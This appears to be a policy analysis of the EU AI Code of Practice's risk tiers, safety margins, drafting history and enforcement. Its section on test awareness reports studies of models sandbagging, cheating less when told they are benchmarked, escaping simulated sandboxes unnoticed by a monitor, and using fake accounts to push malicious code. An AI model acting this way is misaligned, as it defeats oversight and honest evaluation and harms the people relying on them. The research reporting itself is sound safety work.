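Better testing reduces the need for a margin. Appendix 3.2 suggests methods such as extra computing time, better tools and further training. The company could repeat the test with more effort each time. If the score goes from 50% to 58% to 60%, it is levelling off, and a small margin may be enough. If it goes from 40% to 50% to 60%, the company has no reason to think that 60% is the limit.

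Independent evaluators may find what a signatory's own staff missed. If a signatory searches for qualified ones and finds none, Appendix 3.5 lets it continue without them, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### When a model suspects that it is in a test

Extra effort does not solve the problem if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. It can lower capability scores if the model deliberately performs badly, and distort measurements of propensities if the model behaves better than it would in real use.

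The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

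A Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Testers often check a model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, so it matters how much a model can do without writing anything down. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Under Measure 7.5, signatories must tell the AI Office about changes like this if they affect how well safeguards work, and one example given is reasoning becoming less legible to people.

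The AISI results are also relevant to the allowance for safeguards. The researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can do. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

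The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. If a company had set a loss-of-control tier at 20%, the model would exceed it only if refusals were excluded. The higher figure is the right one for a capability tier, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is (Appendix 3.4). But a tier is only partly measurable if it does not specify how to count runs.

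None of these figures gives the size of the margin, because a model can identify a situation as a likely test without changing its behaviour. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier AISI report, says that models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously.

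Experiments that change what the model believes are more useful. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an artificial task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task.

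If a company set a propensity tier at a cheating rate of 20%, Fable 5.2 would be well below it with the extra line, at 7%, and well above it without. With the extra line, the model would still pass if the company halved the tier to 10% as a safety margin. If awareness hides misbehaviour on this scale, the company would have to lower the tier to about 4% to catch a true rate of 20%.

Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered the rate. A company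 that always corrected its estimate in the same direction would therefore sometimes make it worse.

Knowing how often a model suspects a test is not enough to correct for the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It criticises Anthropic for providing little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

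Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 4% of transcripts. If awareness of being evaluated had no effect on misbehaviour, the true rate would be 4%. If awareness suppressed all misbehaviour in 43% of the transcripts, and the rest were typical, the true rate would be 7%. If the share were 96%, as in the AISI test, the true rate would be 100%. A signatory needs to run the same test with and without signs of an evaluation before it can choose a margin between these extremes.

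Even experts who have studied the same model closely can disagree about the cause of a good result. In an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. Improved training would justify a smaller safety margin than test awareness would.

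Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several limitations of its assessment, including that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models' hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes. Measure 4.1 covers these uncertainties, and a signatory that names them in its Model Report must still explain how its safety margin allows for them.

### Several scenarios, each below its tier

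With the company's model, direct attacks on hospitals cause an extra €30 million in damage a year, and the four extra attacks through software suppliers add €40 million. If the company sets a separate €50 million tier for each type of attack, the model stays below both, even though the total is €70 million.

Measure 4.1 applies the acceptance criteria to each systemic risk, which here is cyber offence as a whole. The company should therefore compare the €70 million with its tolerance. It could instead divide the tolerance between the scenarios. With €25 million for each, the limits would be a 28% chance of takeover for direct attacks and a 22.5% chance of breaking into a supplier, both of which the model exceeds.

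Without such a division, a company could make almost any risk look acceptable by splitting it into enough scenarios. Ten scenarios of €10 million each would all be far below the limit, even though they total €100 million. Adding the scenarios together can also overstate the risk, because criminals who switch to attacking suppliers may make fewer direct attacks. METR notes that one risk may need several tiers, such as one for help to novices and another for help to experts, and that its own tiers do not cover every relevant scenario.

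The signatory must also find the "overall systemic risk" acceptable. If each of the four specified systemic risks had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 3.9%. A signatory might accept 1% for each risk and reject 3.9% overall, or accept both, but it has to take a position on the total. This calculation does not work if the risks are linked, for example because the theft of one model would make several disasters more likely.

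The Code provides no method for combining risks, which may not share a unit. Ransomware losses are measured in euros and biological attacks in deaths, but a manipulated election is measured in neither. If a provider's Framework shows only that every risk is below its tier, the provider has not explained why the overall risk is acceptable.

### Going ahead, holding back and the reasons for it

Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale. A company that finds a risk unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, may not just restrict the model to its own staff and continue developing or using it.

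The company does not have to complete its first full assessment until just before release, so it can rely on lighter tests during training. Under METR's template, it runs these tests at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), after each later phase of training, and before the model receives new tools. If the hospital company's test scores were climbing quickly towards 60%, the company would have to prepare safeguards before the model reached that score.

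Once the company has added safeguards, it must assess the risk again. Repeating the same test alone is not enough, because output filters do not change what the model can do without them, and it would still score 60%. The company must show that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It estimated that they would stop between a third and nine tenths of the criminals. If they stop only a third, and the takeover chance is as high as 0.40, the added damage is €40 million, which is within the tolerance. If each attack also costs €20 million, the upper end of the company's range, the added damage is €80 million.

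Measure 4.1 leaves signatories to decide how cautious their inputs should be. A company that used the worst value for every input would rarely release anything, while using only best guesses would leave no safety margin. Measure 7.2 requires signatories to explain their choice. The justification in the Model Report must include details of the safety margins, and the report must describe how the company made the decision to proceed and whether outsiders influenced it.

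The report must also give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the company bases its decision on the €40 million estimate, these could be:

- Criminals find a jailbreak, and the safeguards stop fewer than a sixth of them.
- The average cost of an attack rises above €12.5 million.
- Customers connect the model to tools that raise its score to 75%.

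The first two are the points at which the damage would reach €50 million if nothing else changed, and the third is the original tier. The AI Office could check conditions like these against police statistics, insurance claims and new tests. Measure 7.2 does not require them to be measurable, so a signatory might write only that it would reconsider if "the threat landscape changed materially", which would be much harder to enforce.

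Once one of the conditions occurs, Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report, which involves a new full assessment. If the company causes the change, for instance by adding a tool, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. For other changes, it must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and the model can stay on the market in the meantime unless the company finds the risk unacceptable.

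### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 reduces a signatory's obligations for a model that is no more dangerous than a safe reference model. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model could qualify for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation. For a risk where the model qualifies, the signatory does not have to get independent evaluators to test it before release or offer outside researchers free access to it afterwards.

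The signatory must still decide under Measure 4.1 whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must justify the comparison in the Model Report. If the signatory lacks information about the reference model, or its measurements may be wrong, Appendix 2 requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in the comparison too.

The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. A model that has gone through the full process can then become the reference for the next one. In the hospital example, five successive models could each score 3 points more than the last. Each step would add only €4 million in yearly damage, but together they would raise the score from 60% to 75% and the damage from €30 million to €50 million. The tier should still stop the last model, because it stays the same when the reference model changes. But by then the company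 might have released several models without any independent test of their hacking abilities.

Another weakness is that benchmarks can stop distinguishing between models. If the reference model and the new one both solve every exercise, they score the same even if the new model is far better at real attacks. Appendix 2 partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and by excluding a model if the signatory has other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially increased.

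A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if an incident gives reason to believe that its risks were never acceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or to complete the steps it skipped for every model that relied on the first one.

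## How much of the proposal the Code adopted

The hospital company chose a tolerance of €50 million a year and worked back from it to a test score. Campos and colleagues want every developer to work this way, but under the Code it is optional. The Code contains most parts of the SaferAI scheme but omits the stated tolerance that connects them:

| Part of the SaferAI scheme | What the Code requires | Adopted? |
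|---|---|---|
| A risk model of the steps from the AI model to the harm | Risk modelling with at least state-of-the-art methods (Measure 3.3) | Yes, though numbers are optional |
| An estimate of probability and severity | An estimate for each systemic risk, in numbers or words (Measure 3.4) | In part |
| Thresholds for measurable risk indicators | Measurable tiers based on capabilities (Measure 4.1) | Mostly |
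| Matching thresholds for measured controls | A high-level description of the safeguards for each tier (Measure 1.1) and a Security Goal (Measure 6.1) | In part |
| A stated risk tolerance | Acceptance criteria that the signatory must justify, with no stated level of risk | No |
| A halt if controls fall short | No development, sale or use unless the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2) | Yes |

### Tiers and safeguards without a tolerance

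A risk tier works much like a KRI threshold, because reaching it triggers stronger safeguards. But SaferAI's KRIs also cover changes in the world outside the model. Signatories must monitor such changes too, and Measure 3.5 suggests tracking known malware and public forums. However, signatories do not have to set a level at which these changes trigger any action.

If attempted attacks on hospitals rose from 200 to 300 a year, the company's model would still score 60% and stay below the 75% tier, although its added damage would be €75 million. Under the SaferAI scheme, the company could set a second threshold at, say, 250 attempts a year.

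The Code is further from the proposal on controls. For each tier, the Framework only has to describe the safeguards at a high level, such as identity checks for users. A KCI threshold would specify how well the checks have to work, for example that they must stop nine out of ten criminals. The Code's nearest equivalent to such a threshold is the Security Goal, in which a signatory names the kinds of attackers its security should withstand. Testers could check this by trying to break in as those attackers would. But the goal covers theft and other unauthorised access, not misuse by paying customers. For misuse, Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" but doesn't specify how to measure robustness.

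In the SaferAI scheme, any two of the capability, the controls and the tolerance determine the third. A Framework that follows the Code can give a figure for capability alone. Suppose a company sets a tier at a score of 90%, which corresponds to €70 million of added damage a year without safeguards, and lists identity checks and monitoring as the safeguards it would need. The company is accepting a risk of €7 million a year if these stop nine tenths of the criminals, and €63 million if they stop only a tenth, but the Framework would read the same in both cases. The Model Report must compare the risk with and without safeguards, but that comparison can also be in words.

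The halt rule in Measure 4.2 is as strict as SaferAI's but has a different trigger. Under SaferAI's scheme, development stops when a model has reached the capability threshold but its controls have not reached the required level, whereas under the Code it stops when the signatory itself judges a risk unacceptable or expects to do so soon.

### How the clauses changed from draft to draft

The provisions on risk changed with each of the three drafts and again in the final version:

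| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk indicators | For every dangerous capability and other source of risk | Only as milestones in forecasts | Best efforts, for the main risks | None |
| Required tier | "Intolerable" without safeguards | "Unacceptable", on a common scale where possible | "Unacceptable", at least for the main risks | One that the model has not reached |
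| Estimates | Probability of harm through each pathway | Numbers or words | Numbers where possible and appropriate | Numbers or words |
| Security level | Open question | RAND level 3 | At least RAND level 3 | A goal that the signatory defines |
| Performance indicators | Planned | More than 30 | None | None |
| If the risk is too high | Stopping conditions that each company sets | Stopping conditions that each company sets | "Appropriate steps", such as more safeguards or no release | No development, sale or use |

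The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already required signatories to provide measurable "systemic risk indicators" for the capabilities, tendencies and other factors that could lead to harm. Signatories also had to sort these factors into tiers of severity and map each indicator or tier to safeguards. The drafters were unsure what the tiers should be, and asked readers whether a standard or consensus was forming.

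In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), indicators remained only as changes that a company expected to see before its model reached a tier. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* brought them back, on the grounds that they would make it easier to link risk estimates to acceptance decisions. For the main risks, it required signatories to use their best efforts to express estimates as quantitative metrics that tracked a model's progress towards each tier. These metrics were very close to SaferAI's KRIs.

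The third draft also required every estimate, whether in numbers or words, to be comparable with the acceptance criteria. Under that rule, the hospital company could not have called its risk "moderate" and set its tier at 75% without showing how the two related. The final text has no such rule. When a signatory justifies its tiers, the AI Office can still ask how the estimate relates to them, but the signatory can argue that it need not compare the two directly.

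#### From an "unacceptable" tier to an unreached one

The second and third drafts required a signatory to name a tier at which it would consider the risk unacceptable, at least without safeguards. The final version only requires a tier that the model has not yet reached. The hospital company could meet this requirement with a tier at 80% that leads only to closer monitoring, without saying what score would be too dangerous.

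Even the "unacceptable" tier was not a risk tolerance in SaferAI's sense. One example in the third draft was a model that could fully automate cyber-attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost, and another was a model that sabotages the development of its successors. Neither example includes a probability or an amount of damage, and the drafters said they meant them only to illustrate the structure of a tier.

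However, the third draft allowed a company to define a tier by expected harm or a quantitative risk estimate alone. The hospital company could have written "€50 million of added damage a year" into its Framework as a tier. The final version permits such a figure only in addition to a capability.

The drafters also gave up on making tiers comparable between companies. In December they proposed a "fixed and comparable scale", but they removed it in March because it contradicted letting signatories define tiers in different ways. A regulator therefore cannot assume that two companies whose models are both in "tier 2" accept similar risks.

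#### What became stricter and what disappeared

Some requirements became stricter in the last round. In March, the drafters described risk modelling as useful but not mandatory for developing scenarios. The final version gives it its own Measure and requires methods that are at least state of the art. In the third draft, comparing risks with the signatories' criteria would only "inform" their decision to proceed, whereas Measure 4.2 lets them proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

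The final acceptance criteria also have to cover the overall systemic risk, which the corresponding measure in the March draft did not mention. This goes beyond what companies usually do. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly decide on one risk at a time under their frameworks, which often don't explain how to combine risks.

The drafters also removed a safeguard that resembles the British nuclear rule of making risks as low as reasonably practicable. Under the third draft, from March, a signatory that found a risk acceptable still had to consider whether to reduce it further. Suppose the hospital company's model adds €42 million of damage a year, and a €1 million filter would prevent €10 million of it. The company would have had to consider buying the filter under the third draft, but under Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the final Code, it can stop once it has shown that €42 million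 is acceptable.

The final Measures on acceptance also omit any mention of benefits, which appeared in the first two drafts. In the first draft, a company that had halted a model could justify resuming with a cost-benefit analysis. In the second, the drafters encouraged companies to consider a model's benefits when explaining its release.

The deadline for writing the criteria also moved later. In the second draft, a signatory had to have its Framework ready before the final training run, which is when Campos and colleagues want most of this work done. In the final version, the deadline can be as late as two weeks before release. The drafters also stopped calling the acceptance criteria "pre-defined" in the commitment on acceptance.

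### Why the performance indicators went

The December draft contained more than 30 key performance indicators (KPIs). Unlike key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model is, most of these KPIs measured whether a company had carried out its tasks. For example, one required a company to define an unacceptable tier for 100% of its risks, which it could have done even if it set every tier far too high.

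Other KPIs measured effort. For the highest risk tiers, one required the engineering hours a company spent drawing out its model's abilities to average 75% of the hours spent on its largest non-safety project. Another set a target of two kinds of outside evidence, on average, for the highest tier in a Model Report. A company could meet that target with a literature review and a market analysis, even if it learned very little from them.

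The drafters removed the KPIs in March. In several places, they explained that the KPIs were vulnerable to "specification gaming", or meeting a target to the letter while missing its purpose. They also said that the KPI for engineering hours did not suit the way many companies were organised, and that the KPIs for sharing tools might create perverse incentives. According to the drafting plan in the European Commission's third draft, they "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and readers should not expect KPIs in the final Code.

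This reasoning does not explain why the drafters later removed the risk indicators. They removed the KPIs and restored the risk indicators in the same draft, so they evidently did not think the problem with KPIs ruled out risk indicators. They had also kept the "unacceptable" tier when they dropped the common scale.

Up to March, the drafters explained most changes in notes beneath the text, but the final version has no such notes. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs refer only in general terms to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

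Public comments on the March draft do not point to an obvious objection either. *EU AI Act*, a response from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, welcomed both the measure on acceptance criteria and the one that contained the risk indicators. However, it praised the greater transparency about release decisions and the use of evidence from past incidents, not the indicators themselves.

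### Closer to Koessler than to Campos?

The final text can look more like Koessler and colleagues' proposal than SaferAI's. Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Under Measure 4.1, every tier likewise depends on capabilities, and adding a risk estimate is optional. A signatory must also consider its estimate, but no particular figure would stop a release.

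In March, the drafters limited forecasts to dangerous capabilities, explaining that stakeholders had told them outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to predict. Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds for much the same reason.

Koessler and colleagues derive their capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk that the company chooses first. A signatory can skip this step. It could set its tier at a score of 75% because a competitor did, or because 75% seems comfortably above the 60% its current model scores. The tier would then be a capability threshold of the kind companies already used, not one derived from a risk threshold.

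The Code is also stricter than Koessler and colleagues' proposal once a company has found a risk unacceptable. In their proposal, crossing a risk threshold does not necessarily stop a release, and substantial benefits could justify a lenient capability threshold. Under Measure 4.2, the company must not proceed until the risk is acceptable. This rule is closer to Campos and colleagues' approach. The Code also leaves benefits out of the decision, which is closer to Raman and colleagues' approach.

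The comparison with Koessler and colleagues therefore holds for what signatories measure, but not for what they must do when a risk is too high. It also makes the largest omission harder to see, because both proposals start from a chosen level of risk.

### Evidence of influence

One person, Markus Anderljung, worked on both Koessler and colleagues' paper and the Code. He was the paper's third author and a vice-chair of the Code's working group on governance. A different group, under Matthias Samwald, was responsible for risk assessment. All nine chairs and vice-chairs signed the introduction to the safety section in March, so Anderljung could have commented on the acceptance criteria, but the signatures do not show who proposed them.

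SaferAI's framework, by Campos and colleagues, was published in early 2025, after the first two drafts of the Code. The indicators, tiers and mapping to safeguards in the November draft therefore cannot have come from that paper, although SaferAI may have promoted the same ideas earlier. The return of the indicators in March may reflect some influence from the paper, but the drafters could just as well have gone back to their own first version.

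The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Their notes refer to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the people or organisations behind a change. In April 2026, nine months after the Code came out, Ziosi, one of the drafters, and her co-authors cited Campos and colleagues for the argument that it would help to apply thresholds as consistently as aviation does. This shows that she took the proposal seriously.

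The drafts contain clearer evidence of other influences. The second and third drafts name RAND's security levels, and the final version still refers to the RAND report. Both drafts also cite the pledge that AI companies made in Seoul, for a provision on disclosing outside input into decisions. The wording of the "intolerable" tier in the first draft closely resembles that of the pledge.

The drafters also wrote in December that they wanted to stay close to existing risk management standards. Campos and colleagues took their methods from the same tradition, and Koessler and colleagues discuss the Seoul pledge at length. Common sources could explain much of the resemblance, even if neither paper directly influenced the Code.

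### Campos's appraisal

Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI and is the first author of its proposal, said in an August 2025 talk that the Code had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*). Many of the improvements he described have little to do with the chain from tolerance to indicators. He praised the lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies, the random samples of test results for the AI Office, the reporting of serious incidents, and the requirement to make particular executives responsible for risk.

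He praised the risk assessment itself most for requiring companies to estimate risk. Some had probably done so internally, he said, but none had published the results, because they feared bad publicity. He said the estimates would be "semi-quantitative" at first, meaning orders of magnitude or ranges. For example, a company might estimate that, with its planned safeguards, the chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than 1,000 people was between 1% and 10%.

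Campos was right that Measure 3.4 makes an estimate compulsory. However, the measure does not require a range, so a signatory could describe the same danger simply as "critical". The gain is smaller than his example suggests, because a government could compare a range with its own tolerance for mass-casualty attacks but could not do that with the word "critical".

Campos's best answer would be that the requirement can become more demanding. He expected that if researchers developed a better method, the AI Office could ask companies to adopt it within about eight to twelve months, because the Code requires state-of-the-art methods. This is plausible for the methods behind an estimate but less so for its format, since Measure 3.4 expressly permits qualitative estimates. To require a numerical estimate, the AI Office would have to argue that a qualitative one was inadequate for a particular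 risk. It would have the best chance with cyber offence, where researchers have already published numerical ranges.

Campos was less impressed by the acceptance decision, which he thought would change little about what companies already did. He cared most about the requirement that tiers be measurable. He said that no company was systematically stating in advance, for all its risks, that it would stop when a model reached, say, 70% on a given test. The Code requires signatories to define such a tier, but they do not have to say that they would stop there, because the drafters removed the "unacceptable" tier.

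He also thought the halt rule would stop companies from relying on improvised safeguards when their planned ones were not ready, which he believed Anthropic's policy at the time allowed. Measure 4.2, however, lets a company use a temporary safeguard if it can show that the safeguard makes the risk acceptable and will keep it so. For example, if the hospital company's permanent identity checks were late, it could release the model to 50 hand-picked customers in the meantime.

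On security, Campos said that the Code in effect requires RAND's level 3, although it no longer names it. The text supports him well. The second and third drafts described that level as protection against well-resourced non-state attackers, including insiders. Measure 6.1 still requires every Security Goal to cover non-state outsiders and insiders, but it no longer specifies how well resourced they are, so a signatory has some room to assume weaker attackers.

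Campos named two gaps, the lack of mandatory whistleblower protection and limited transparency towards the public. He did not mention the missing risk tolerance, although his framework starts with one. He also had an interest in the parts he praised most, risk modelling and estimation. He described them as areas where SaferAI was working and where better methods could quickly become requirements.

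The talk also contains one of the few outside accounts of the final drafting round. Campos noted that all three drafts had included whistleblower protection before the drafters cut it. He guessed that one of the largest companies had pushed for the change, but said he was not sure. He did not explain the loss of the risk indicators.

### Measurable tiers but little practical guidance

The final Code requires tiers to be measurable, though it does not require quantitative indicators of risk. A signatory will usually need a test score or a similar figure to make a tier measurable, so the Code can fairly be described as requiring measurable capability thresholds.

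*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2025) examines more than 40 regulatory documents, including the Code. It finds that the rules set detailed structural requirements for risk assessment but give companies too little practical guidance on how to carry it out.

They mistakenly define the Framework's "trigger points" as amounts of computing power that determine when additional legal obligations apply, which confuses trigger points with the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In the Code, trigger points are the times a signatory chooses for lighter tests of its model.

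Their criticism of the guidance does fit Measure 4.1. The text requires measurable tiers, a safety margin and a justification, but the Measures do not specify how to convert a test score into a probability of harm, how large the margin should be, or how much harm is acceptable. Campos and colleagues could not fully solve the conversion problem either. Better technical methods will not settle how much harm is acceptable, and the drafters left that decision to each signatory.

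## Who sets the acceptable level of risk and who checks it

The hospital company itself decided that €50 million of added damage a year was acceptable. A competitor could accept €120 million, or set no figure, and still follow the Code if it could justify its criteria. Reviewers agree that the Code gives companies this freedom, but they disagree about how serious a weakness it is and whether regulators know enough to set a level themselves.

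### The case for letting companies choose

CSET acknowledges that providers set the acceptable level of risk themselves, and that other people might tolerate a different level. It defends this arrangement because companies must write down their criteria beforehand, so they cannot loosen them when they want to release a model. According to CSET, almost no company had defined an acceptable level before the Code. Companies instead decided at the time of release, when commercial interests could easily make them less cautious.

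The final text only partly supports this defence. The Code makes it hard for a company to change a tier unnoticed, but the company can still set or change one when it already knows most of its test results. If the hospital company's next model scored 78%, the company could raise its tier from 75% to 95% two weeks before release and give a reason in the changelog. The AI Office would receive the new Framework within five business days, which might leave it about a week to object before release.

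In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, Soder and Prović (2025) also see fixed criteria as progress. They count pre-defined thresholds among the details that the Code adds to companies' existing safety policies. They consider the Code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary pledges, and unlike those pledges, it has a law with fines behind it. They also say that regulators of a fast-moving technology face a dilemma, because very specific rules soon become obsolete and vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

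Soder and Prović hope that Model Reports and incident logs will build up a record of which risk assessments predicted harm well. Regulators could later use this record to choose a common limit, but it would be of little use if it contained only ratings such as "moderate".

Henry Papadatos, a co-author of SaferAI's framework, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that standardised thresholds would be more consistent, but he thinks they are hard to define for every risk while AI risk management is so new. This difficulty is part of the scientific argument against a common limit, but Papadatos still wants future regulation to work towards explicit limits, as in aviation.

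This argument is much stronger for harmful manipulation than for cyber offence, and it does not show that companies should make the choice. If the evidence is too weak for the Commission to defend a limit of €50 million, it is also too weak for the hospital company to defend one. The company knows its own model better, which helps it estimate the damage but not decide how much damage hospitals should have to bear.

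### The case against

Companies earn money from releasing a model, while much of the possible harm falls on people who have no say in the decision. The researchers who proposed risk thresholds therefore wanted regulators to set them. Public opinion does not clearly favour either companies or regulators. Soder and Prović cite surveys in which 82% of American voters said technology executives could not regulate themselves, but 63% believed that government regulators lacked an adequate understanding of new technologies. A majority wanted universities, ethicists and civil society to help set the standards.

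Soder and Prović see the broad consultation on the Code as a possible answer to this mistrust. But the participants worked out a procedure, and each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk without having to consult anyone. Under Measure 1.1, its Framework need only describe whether, and by what process, outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed.

Separate limits also protect hospitals less than they appear to, because the most lenient company in effect sets the level for everyone. Suppose four companies each accept €50 million of added damage a year and a fifth accepts €120 million, which corresponds to a 60% chance of a takeover. Criminals can use the fifth company's model, so hospitals face up to €120 million of added damage however careful the other four are.

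Regulators may not notice which company is the most lenient. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026) reports that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the results are difficult to compare. The paper's nine recommendations include having companies link each capability threshold to a named response and report in a standard format how much their models help with biological work.

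In the Tech Policy Press article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) gives an example of a choice that can make results hard to compare. When OpenAI tested what its model GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able but unwilling. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but points out that it is a decision about whether it is better to overestimate an ability or to miss it. OpenAI's report does not separate this decision from the purely technical ones.

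How refusals are counted can change whether a model exceeds a risk tier. In AISI's weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs if refusals count as failures, but in about 80% under OpenAI's rule, which counts them as successes. If a tier were set at 50%, the model would exceed it only under OpenAI's rule.

Martino Lena argues that the Code requires companies to justify their acceptance criteria but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. Yet Lena also calls it "overly optimistic" to ask regulators for fixed safety standards, given how fast the technology is changing. Lena instead proposes a public taxonomy in which the AI Office would list the steps that require companies to make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Each company would then add its decisions and the principles behind them.

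Under such a taxonomy, the hospital company would have to record that it accepts €50 million of damage and explain why. The AI Office could immediately see that a competitor accepts €120 million. This would make the companies' limits much easier to compare, but the competitor's higher limit would still not break any rule.

Public scrutiny could put pressure on such a company, but the Code does little to enable it. CSET criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish even summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only under limited conditions. A hospital association that might object to the €120 million would probably not know about it.

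The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code did not take a public position on who should set the acceptable level of risk. In their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and ask the Commission for regular reviews of the text, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. They evidently expected the requirements to develop, but they did not mention adding a common risk tolerance.

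Industry's objections were broader. AI Frontiers reports that 46 technology chief executives signed a letter asking for a two-year pause on the obligations for general-purpose models as a whole. Companies have less reason to object to choosing their own risk criteria, since a common limit would leave them less freedom.

### What the AI Office can do about a weak criterion

Suppose again that the hospital company has set its tier at 90%, this time without giving a reason, and releases the model that scores 85% and adds €63 million of damage a year. The AI Office has four main powers it could use:

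| Power under the AI Act | Possible use against the company |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Ask why the tier is at 90% and how the experts arrived at €63 million |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Run its own takeover test to check the score of 85% |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Ask the company to comply with its duties, add safeguards or restrict the model |
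| Impose fines | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office's powers are most useful when a company has broken its own rule. If the Office tested the model and got a score of 93%, which is above the company's own tier, the company would have to explain why its testers got a lower score and why it had gone ahead.

If the AI Office also got 85%, it would have to challenge the tier itself. It could first object that the company had not justified the 90%, as Measure 4.1 requires. The company might reply that a model at the tier would add €70 million of damage, which is small compared with what hospitals lose each year to all computer failures. If the AI Office found this unconvincing, it would have to argue from the general duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks, because neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure to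 show that €70 million is too much.

In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where the scientific data does not allow a complete assessment. However, the only stated consequence is that companies should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, not that they should accept less risk when they are uncertain.

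The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Papadatos doubts that fines of this size will deter developers that already spend far more than they earn, because they could treat a fine as a manageable cost.

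Losing access to the market could be worse than a fine. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict access to a model as well as fine its provider. If the €20 billion developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, a two-month ban would cost it about €670 million in revenue, more than the largest possible fine. The AI Office would need good evidence for such a drastic step, which would be easier to defend if the company had exceeded a clear limit.

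### The first requests for information

The AI Office's first formal requests, of 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included developers of the most advanced models. The Commission had not written to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

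Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

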